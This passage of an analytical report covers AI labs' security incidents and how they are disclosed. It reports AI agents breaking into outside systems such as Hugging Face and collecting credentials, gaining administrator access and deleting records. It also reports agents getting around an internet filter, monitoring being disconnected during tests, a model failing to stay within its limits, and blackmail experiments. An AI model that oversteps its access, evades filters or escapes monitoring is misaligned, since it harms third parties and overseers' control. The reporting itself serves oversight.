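The Times did not name those executives, and it dated the e-mails only to "months before" the break-ins. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but it did not report that either man received the e-mails.

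OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times printed no denial that the e-mails existed. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. The lawsuit is a reason to want to see the e-mails in full, but little reason to think the Times misreported them, since OpenAI could check them on its own servers.

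Wired reported in August that staff blamed the rush to release. In July, one person told Reuters that earlier tests had revealed cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. Reuters could not establish whether this was related to the break-in. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The source's claim fits the employees' complaint, though the source could be one of the same employees.

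### Older warnings about stolen secrets

Five people told Reuters that employees had been raising concerns about OpenAI's corporate security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, NDTV's reprint of a Reuters article of 4 November. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

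They mainly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain OpenAI's technology. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which other companies run. OpenAI replied that it holds its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the shared repository does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security.

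In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, concerns about insiders were justified. OpenAI is not the only developer with reported security problems. In late October, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

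Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. Reuters did not report that any of the three had raised this before July, so they may have identified the problem only afterwards.

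### The theft of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), reprinted from The New York Times. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of the breach when the Times reported it in July 2024.

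Two unnamed people told the Times that the executives kept the hack quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The lack of stolen customer data is a fair reason not to alarm customers, who had nothing to fix. But the executives' belief about the hacker is a poor reason not to call the FBI, which is better able than an AI company to find out whom a hacker works for. OpenAI told Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", which doesn't explain why it kept quiet.

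OpenAI had published nothing about the incident, so this was not selective disclosure of the kind seen in the Hugging Face posts. The company had told its whole staff, yet the news took more than a year to get out, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on employees to bring incidents to light.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 about the danger that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members after the theft. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He says the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but the real motive was political. OpenAI said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation", that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the theft before he joined. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissal. Colleagues considering their own memos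 couldn't be sure either, and may have kept quiet to be safe.

### Did the warnings predict the break-ins?

Agents could break into Hugging Face and stay unnoticed for days only because several things went wrong. A warning predicted the failure only if it came beforehand and identified one of the weaknesses that contributed to it.

The two employees' e-mails pass this test for monitoring. OpenAI later admitted that it had used its automated monitoring much less on research runs than elsewhere. The action plan in its August report includes "enhanced monitoring and alerting" for its research systems and a more centralised response to incidents. But no one has reported that the employees foresaw that agents would work together or attack other companies.

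Better monitoring might not have been enough, since on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The executives' reported answer about release dates suggests that staff might not have felt free to stop it. But nobody has shown that the two events are connected, and the on-call staff may never have heard of the e-mails.

The complaint about sandbox reviews came from a fear that outsiders would get into the sandboxes, and Reuters' sources did not anticipate the agents getting out. Regular reviews might still have helped. A routine check might well have flagged the login that all the agents shared on the package server in May, but it would have been less likely to find the unknown flaw that the agents used in July. The warnings about China and the shared code repository did not predict the agents' behaviour.

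The reported warnings are also a selective sample, because reporters looked for them after the break-ins. Employees of a large company worry about many things, and nobody writes articles about the worries that came to nothing. OpenAI makes a similar point in its own defence when it writes of the early signals "with the benefit of hindsight", as Axios quotes it. Judging the employees' foresight would require a list of every concern staff raised that spring, with its date and outcome, which only OpenAI could compile.

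The e-mails still deserve more credit than this suggests. A company that lets a model practise hacking with its refusals reduced should watch what the model does, and people could ask for that without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

### Hacktron's break-in

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face case, researchers from the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the researchers' post, in which they say they combined two serious flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They had used Anthropic's Claude to help develop the attack. From an employee's account they reached the shared code repository that worried OpenAI's staff, submitted a proposed change to prove they had got in, and stopped. The operation took less than 72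 hours, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*.

Stuckey was hostile at first. In a Slack channel the two companies shared, he wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to messages the Times saw. "We just felt like they were angry at us," said Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

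Stuckey had some reason to object, because security researchers usually try to prove a flaw on their own accounts, and Hacktron had taken over real employees' accounts. But a milder demonstration might not have shown how far an attacker could get.

India TV News reports that OpenAI fixed its side of the problem in about 14 hours. The Times wrote that OpenAI at first disregarded the outside researchers who contacted it, but that does not describe this case well. OpenAI acted quickly on Hacktron's warning because it reached the head of security directly and came with proof. OpenAI took the flaw seriously but resented the people who had found it. That resentment is also harmful, because the next researcher who expects an angry reply may publish a flaw without warning or sell it.

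The payment was small for access to a company's internal code. OpenAI explained that one of the flaws was in another company's software and so fell outside its bug bounty programme, though an attacker could still have exploited it.

The story had reached the press by 18 September, nearly eight weeks after the break-in, when The Express Tribune published *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Security researchers commonly wait at least that long before publishing so that everyone affected can install a fix, and here another company's customers may have needed one. The delay therefore doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiding the case.

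### The Objective-See Foundation's report

In September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies the security of Apple's computers, found a flaw in the ChatGPT application for Mac. The flaw could expose a user's entire chat history and let an attacker act through the application. Patrick Wardle of the foundation told the Times that the report "languished" in OpenAI's bug bounty programme. The report reached the right engineers only after he wrote to friends at the company and to Stuckey, who all responded well. OpenAI recorded the fix on 25 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), and paid the foundation $500.

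Wardle thought the payment was low for such a severe flaw, which he called extremely easy to exploit. But the flaw could harm only people whose computers already had malicious software on them, and there is no evidence that anyone used it. This partly justifies the small payment, but it doesn't justify the wait. OpenAI's spokesperson Shane Bauer again conceded that the company needs to act faster. Wardle has since reported another flaw, in the link between ChatGPT and OpenAI's assistant Dots, which the company was still reviewing in early October.

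OpenAI handled a report better the following month. The security firm Parameter Labs told the bounty programme on 18 October about a flaw that could expose private chats. OpenAI confirmed it three days later, raised its rating to critical and fixed it by 26 October, according to РБК-Украина's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку*. The firm, which had tested only on its own accounts, received $5,000. One quick case doesn't prove that OpenAI has repaired the programme, especially as this flaw was more dangerous to ordinary users than Wardle's and would have stood out among other reports.

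On 2 November OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards. In the company's example, the payment for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI will also top up rewards from the previous 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The payments to Hacktron and Objective-See came too early to qualify, since the Times reported them on 29 September.

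Higher rewards address the complaint about money, but Wardle's report stalled before anyone had set a reward for it. They may also add to the backlog of reports. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used open-source project, ended its bounties in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many written by AI. If OpenAI has the same problem, it needs more people to read reports as well as higher rewards.

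### What moved a warning forward

| Warning | Sent to | What held it up | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring of tests | Executives | Release dates | Apparently nothing until after the break-ins |
| Aschenbrenner's memo on China | Some board members | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hacktron | OpenAI's security chief, among others | A quarrel over methods, but not the fix | Proof of access |
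| Objective-See | Bug bounty programme | The queue | Friends at OpenAI and its security chief |
| Parameter Labs | Bug bounty programme | Nothing serious | The normal process |

The outside researchers had two advantages over the employees. They could demonstrate the flaw, which settled whether it was real. Employees who wanted more monitoring could only point out that it was missing, and an executive in a hurry could reply that nothing bad had happened yet. The researchers could also publish if OpenAI did nothing, while an employee would probably be fired for publishing.

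Wardle is well known in his field and had friends at the company. A researcher with the same finding but no contacts there would presumably have kept waiting.

Press attention may have prompted OpenAI to act on some of the older complaints. Reuters reports that OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" after the agency asked about the employees' warnings. OpenAI's partner in the sprint is Cathedral Systems, the firm that had just hacked Anthropic. But OpenAI had begun some of this work earlier. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, one of Reuters' sources said. That change was more likely a response to the attack on Hugging Face than to questions from journalists.

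### Protection for employees who speak

In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. They said OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing the company, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Several current employees signed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had by then told former employees that it would not enforce most of these agreements. It also set up an anonymous hotline for staff, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

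The letter's main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried its signatories was legal. California's general whistleblower law has this gap. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a superior, but until recently, for example, no law required a developer to monitor its tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Developers also may not use contracts, including non-disparagement agreements, to prevent these reports. The same protections apply when an employee has good reason to believe that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous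 internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53 might not protect the two employees at OpenAI, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who warned that nobody was watching the tests would also have to explain how that posed a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. It might be easier to argue that OpenAI was not following its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs.

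If the e-mails did qualify, the complaint could have gone through the internal channel to the board, bypassing the executives who had turned it down. OpenAI's own disclosure procedure of September 2026 is weaker here because employees who disagree with a decision can appeal only to senior leadership. Nobody has reported whether the two employees used the hotline.

SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to a newspaper, which is how the public learned of the e-mails. It also does not cover contractors or the staff of outside testing firms such as Irregular, who may see a failure before the developer does.

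The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It covers contractors as well as employees, and workers could not sign away its protection in an employment contract. As introduced, it protects people who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, a description that Aschenbrenner's memo would easily fit. Complaints about monitoring, which came closest to predicting the break-ins, would be protected only if they concerned a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

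Existing federal rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible violation of securities law. This protection matters more as a company prepares to sell shares, because a false statement to investors about its safety could be such a violation.

### Protection for outside researchers

People outside a company have no job there to lose, but the company can sue them or close their accounts. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take either step against researchers who test its systems in good faith and report what they find. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. A company's safe harbour usually covers only people who follow its rules, so Hacktron,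 which took over employees' accounts, may have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a wider system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard form, and developers would accept reports about much more than software bugs and offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would pass each report on to every company it concerns, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

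OpenAI has adopted some of this. In March, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for ways to misuse its products that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Arghire reports that the program pays up to $7,500, at the company's discretion. OpenAI (2025) also promises to give technical flaws reported by outsiders a number and an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaw Wardle found has an entry. There is no comparable public catalogue in which OpenAI must list what its agents do during tests.

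The Safety Bug Bounty covers OpenAI's products, but the agents that broke into outside systems were mostly in training or internal testing, where no outsider could have examined them. The volunteers who traced agents to the German wiki and RubyGems found evidence of what the agents had already done, which is not the kind of flaw a bounty programme covers. Because they mostly read public pages, they had less need than Hacktron for a promise that they wouldn't be sued. But they did need someone who would take their reports and alert the owners of the affected sites. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could still decline to alert them.

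A shared centre might have been most useful to the developers and testers themselves. It could have given AISI Anthropic's July finding about Mythos 5 before AISI began its own test of the model.

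## How competition and stock market listings shape disclosure

Developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and admitting that a model broke into someone's systems could drive all three away. Since October 2026 one developer, Anthropic, has also had to describe such break-ins to people buying its shares. Its S-1 is the first prospectus from a company whose main business is training frontier models, and investors can sue if it is misleading.

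### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June and published the filing on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, devoted 38 pages to them, about 14% of the main body of its prospectus. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks, so the length alone proves little.

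Some of the document's contents are much rarer. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It wrote that it can't fully assess a model's safety if the model notices it is being tested. It also admitted that it might recognise a sharp acceleration in AI development only after the fact, because its indicators lag, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft for Reuters in September, wrote that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

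Anthropic was less open about what it spends on preventing this. It called its safety work "resource-intensive", but Wang and Soni found no spending figure in the draft. The closest public figure is from September, when Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries. An annual figure in dollars would help investors judge Anthropic's claim that the market will reward safe AI.

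### Warnings and past events in securities law

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had warned publicly about extinction for five years before it had to tell the regulator about that risk. The difference between public warnings and regulatory disclosure matters because a company is far more exposed to lawsuits over a prospectus than over an essay.

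Lawyers have good reason to include almost anything that might happen in an S-1's list of risks, even though the SEC discourages generic risk factors. Nobody sues because a listed risk never materialized, and a specific warning can help the company in court if one does. Leaving out a warning is riskier, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the document misstated a material fact or omitted one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

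A broad warning about a risk can mislead readers once the harm has happened. A company that writes "hackers could steal our data" after a theft implies that none has happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and kept quiet until The Wall Street Journal reported it that October. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had meanwhile told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case. The law is still not fully settled, because the Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case against Facebook but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

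Anthropic seems to have followed this rule in the S-1. According to NDTV Profit, it described the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as a past event, with roughly 30 targets and a limited number of successful intrusions. A year after its first report on the campaign, it still did not say how many intrusions had succeeded. Press accounts differ on how Anthropic treated blackmail by its models. CBS News reports a warning that models could engage in it, while Diario Popular reports that Anthropic had already observed similar behaviour. Anthropic had published experiments in 2025 in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, so describing blackmail only as a possibility would have been risky.

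### The same incidents in the filing and in Anthropic's posts

In the S-1, Anthropic reported that four of its models had got into outside systems during cyber evaluations, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed one person's personal data.

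NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had already published three of the cases in July and a fourth in September. The model that gained administrator access was probably the early Claude Opus 4.6 from the fourth case, because none of the three in the July post fits the description. Some details of the cases may still have been new. The July post doesn't include the length of the sessions, and a reader might not have guessed that a model had worked for more than a day.

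Anthropic also described the cause differently in the filing. In July it had blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests. According to NDTV's account of the filing, an error in tests with an outside partner left the internet connected despite instructions to disable it. If Anthropic gave Irregular those instructions, the fault was mostly Irregular's. But "instructions" may refer only to the prompts, in which Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access.

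Press reports of the filing mention the changed settings but not Opus 4.7's deletion of records at another company, which Anthropic had acknowledged in September. Even one of the longer accounts, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, doesn't mention the deletion. This suggests that Anthropic left it out of the filing or gave it little prominence.

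The filing did disclose that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for more than a month on its next flagship model to protect its technology against theft. Anthropic appears not to have announced this before. The delay is material because it can postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead. Securities law is good at bringing out such facts, but much worse at bringing out what happened to a company when a model entered its database, because that hardly affects the value of Anthropic's shares.

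Competition had already influenced Anthropic's first account. In its July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all favourable to Anthropic. One was that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. In the S-1, Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that its models had coordinated, which OpenAI could not have said of its own agents.

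Companies preparing to sell shares also have a legal reason to say little outside the prospectus. Anthropic declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing the quiet-period rules that limit a company's public statements around an offering. These rules are meant to stop companies from promoting their shares, and they did not prevent Anthropic from disclosing on 25 October, the day before it published the S-1, that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get voter counts from the state of Georgia.

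### Candour or understatement

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the filing and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He points out that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats keeping models under control mostly as an ordinary technical matter. He also thinks it understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

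Anthropic's own people have made statements elsewhere that support him. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The passages that reporters quote from the S-1 contain no such probabilities or dates, and they tend to add a condition, such as that AI could be catastrophic "if not developed and deployed responsibly".

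Other readers were struck by how much Anthropic admitted. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to compete over more autonomous AI while admitting that safety may not keep up. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thought Anthropic had gone a little further than usual but still considered the filing typical of its kind. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* leaves open whether the risk factors are "unusually candid or boilerplate".

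Both readings hold up because Anthropic was unusually open about what could go wrong but said much less about how likely it thinks this is. The law encourages this, since a list of dangers protects the company, while an estimate could turn out wrong and nobody requires one. Hubinger's figure is also his own, and Anthropic may have no agreed figure to publish. But someone who read only the S-1 would come away less worried than someone who had listened to Anthropic's staff. The warning about extinction appears in the same 93 pages as warnings about retaining staff and opposition to data centres.

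### What investors did with the warnings

Demand for the shares was strong despite the risk factors. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its initial range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record, and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at about $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

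Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by several hundred billion dollars during October and early November. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links the fall to a briefing on the company's finances and a sharp drop in technology shares on 5 November. Neither had much to do with safety. If break-ins barely affect the share price, reporting them neither hurts nor helps a listed developer much.

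The new shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic release models faster. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

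The pressure is more likely to come from Anthropic's bills. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. OpenAI's executives reportedly gave employees a similar reason for not slowing down tests, citing release dates.

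### When silence counts as bad news

Anthropic left its third-quarter revenue blank in the October filing, and some readers concluded that it was hiding poor results. Mowshowitz thought it could not have finished its accounts to the required standard in 26 days, and The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* offered a similar explanation. Anthropic filled in the figures on 2 November. Revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, but the company had gone from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

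Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why buyers become suspicious when a seller discloses nothing. They consider a seller that can withhold evidence about its product but can't fake it. Buyers who hear nothing will pay only for the average quality of the sellers that stay silent. The best sellers' products are worth more than that, so they disclose. This lowers the average among the rest, so the next best disclose too, and so on until only the worst have any reason to stay silent and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is of the worst quality.

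This argument assumes that buyers know the seller has evidence. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped that assumption. If a firm may have no evidence, and can't prove that it has none, then a firm with bad news can stay silent, and buyers can't tell it from a firm that has no evidence.

A simple example shows how much a firm can hide. Suppose the firm's value, v, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the firm has evidence of v with probability p. Buyers pay what they expect the firm to be worth, and they pay x for a firm that stays silent. A firm with evidence therefore discloses it if v is above x and stays silent if v is below x.

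To find x, one has to work out who is silent. A share 1 − p of all firms have no evidence, and their average value is 1/2. A further share px have evidence but hide it, and their average value is x/2, because their values lie between 0 and x. The price of a silent firm is the average across both groups:

x = [(1 − p)(1/2) + px(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying out gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

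x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the firm has evidence (p) | It discloses above (x) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

For an AI developer, p is roughly the chance that it has found out what its models did. When monitoring is weak, outsiders can easily believe that a silent developer doesn't know, so one that does know can stay silent without raising much suspicion. OpenAI's ignorance was believable because it had 50 petabytes of stored records that nobody had fully reviewed. As monitoring improves, silence becomes more suspicious. OpenAI now says it monitors training in real time, and anyone who believes this should be less willing to accept in future that it had not noticed something.

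But better monitoring at first increases concealment. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of all firms hiding bad news rises from 21% to 25%, because more of them have something to hide. The share then falls to 9% when p is 0.99. A developer that has just started searching its records may therefore be more likely to conceal an incident than when it never looked.

Dye's example has no outsiders who might discover the evidence themselves. Suppose there are some, and they find out v half the time. If the only consequence is that the price moves to v, the firm discloses no more than before, since it loses nothing by waiting. But suppose a firm caught keeping quiet also loses 0.2 in lawsuits and lost trust. Let s be the price of a silent firm that nobody has exposed. A firm with evidence can expect (v − 0.2)/2 + s/2 if it keeps quiet, so it discloses whenever v is above s − 0.2. With p at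 0.5, the disclosure threshold falls from 0.41 to about 0.23.

Outsiders therefore have to discover an incident, and someone also has to penalize the developer for not disclosing it. The chance of discovery also varies because some agents leave no public trace.

The value v is what the firm is worth to its buyers. Harm to other people counts only if it changes v, for instance through a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of customers. OpenAI's agents created days of work for the moderator of a German wiki, but if no customer or investor cares, v stays the same. The developer then gains nothing financially by telling anyone, and writing the report takes time.

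### How well the theory fits

Google's seven weeks of silence fit the theory well, since outsiders had no particular reason to think it had anything to report. Meta's shorter silence also ended only when journalists found out. Both companies might have published soon anyway, though this is less likely for Google, which believed its model had done no harm.

A case at Anthropic is also consistent with the theory. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key and were using its models for other purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic later described the case in a published Risk Report. Staying silent was riskier because someone outside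 the company already knew, but Anthropic may have reported the case simply because it belonged in such a report.

Companies also share good news readily when they need money. In October OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic listed, two people told Reuters. One of them said OpenAI had told investors that its growth had accelerated since the launch of Astra. During the same weeks, OpenAI was notifying organisations whose systems its agents had entered or probed. Nobody has reported whether it told investors about those cases. US law forbids misleading investors in private share sales as well as public ones, but OpenAI does not have to publish what it tells them.

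Anthropic's July disclosure is harder to explain. None of the victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the break-ins, and it still published within a week. Irregular also knew, so the cases might have come out anyway. Timing may also have mattered, because after OpenAI's admission people had reason to suspect every developer of something just as bad, and Anthropic's three cases were milder than that. In the example's terms, x had fallen, and news that would have been worth hiding in June was worth publishing in July. The list of favourable comparisons in Anthropic's post supports this reading. The timing doesn't explain why Anthropic in September published evidence against its own account, although METR was about to see the transcripts.

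OpenAI gave up more with its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. With a rival's record share sale weeks away, a company that cared only about impressing investors would have been tempted to release the model.

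Self-interest could still explain part of the decision. AISI published its finding about Astra's unrequested attacks on the same day, so OpenAI had to expect outsiders to find the same fault in the next model. An attack on a customer's systems would also have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready by about the start of December. Knowing when OpenAI made the decision, and whether it had seen AISI's results by then, would help distinguish caution from self-interest.

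Pauses in training are also hard to reconcile with the theory, though some more than others. Anthropic delayed its new model to stop anyone from stealing its technology, which it would have had a strong financial reason to do even if it cared about nobody else. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent got around an internet filter that mainly protects outsiders. That pause is better evidence that the company will accept losses for other people's safety, though the Australian and American governments were watching it closely that week.

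Customers may also reward candour, in which case reporting an incident is not bad news in the model's sense. Anthropic tells investors that they do, and it stresses safety when selling to businesses. Its revenue rose by 47% in the quarter in which it disclosed four break-ins. Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models, competition from Astra and problems with data retention. None of this proves that customers liked the disclosures, which they may not have read.

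### Commercial ties with affected parties

Outsiders can put pressure on developers that stay silent only if they are willing to speak themselves, and many of them do business with the developers. On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells OpenAI the chips used to train its models, and in 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In November Nvidia also took part in Anthropic's private sale of shares.

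A week after the announcement, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a satirical risk factor that companies hacked by AI are more likely to sell themselves to Nvidia than to sue. Nobody has produced evidence that the break-in was connected to the sale. Hugging Face had published its full timeline by the end of July, so up to then it had not kept quiet to please a buyer.

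The purchase could discourage Hugging Face from suing OpenAI or publishing damaging new findings, because OpenAI is an important customer of its owner, Nvidia. But Nvidia also profits when people run open models on its chips, and has no obvious interest in protecting OpenAI's reputation. A fair test would be whether Hugging Face publishes its own report on the two user accounts that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May. Investors may also learn less after the sale, since a break-in that would have taken up pages in a Hugging Face prospectus may be too small to mention in Nvidia's filings.

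Anthropic has similar ties. Google and Amazon compete with it, sell it computing power, and each own more than $100 billion of its shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in the private sale. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If a Claude agent broke into one of these companies' systems, the company would have to weigh complaining publicly against the risk to its own investment. No one has reported such a case.

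OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them, so commercial ties could greatly affect what the public learns. An organisation may ask for anonymity to avoid embarrassment or to keep a supplier or investor happy, and the public can't tell which. Even Clément Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power from OpenAI, if granted, would have given Hugging Face a reason to soften any criticism of the company.

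Large technology companies have the security staff and logs to detect an AI agent and trace where it came from, but they are the most likely to be a developer's customer, supplier or shareholder. The moderator of the German wiki had no such ties and nothing to lose by complaining, but could see only that somebody kept filling the site with strange pages.

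## What reporting laws would have required

No law in force in the summer of 2026 clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, RubyGems or the Australian government that its agents had been in their systems. Frontier AI laws require developers to report to a public authority instead, and most of the 2026 break-ins did too little physical or financial damage to require a report.

### Who must report what, and to whom

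California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
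- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
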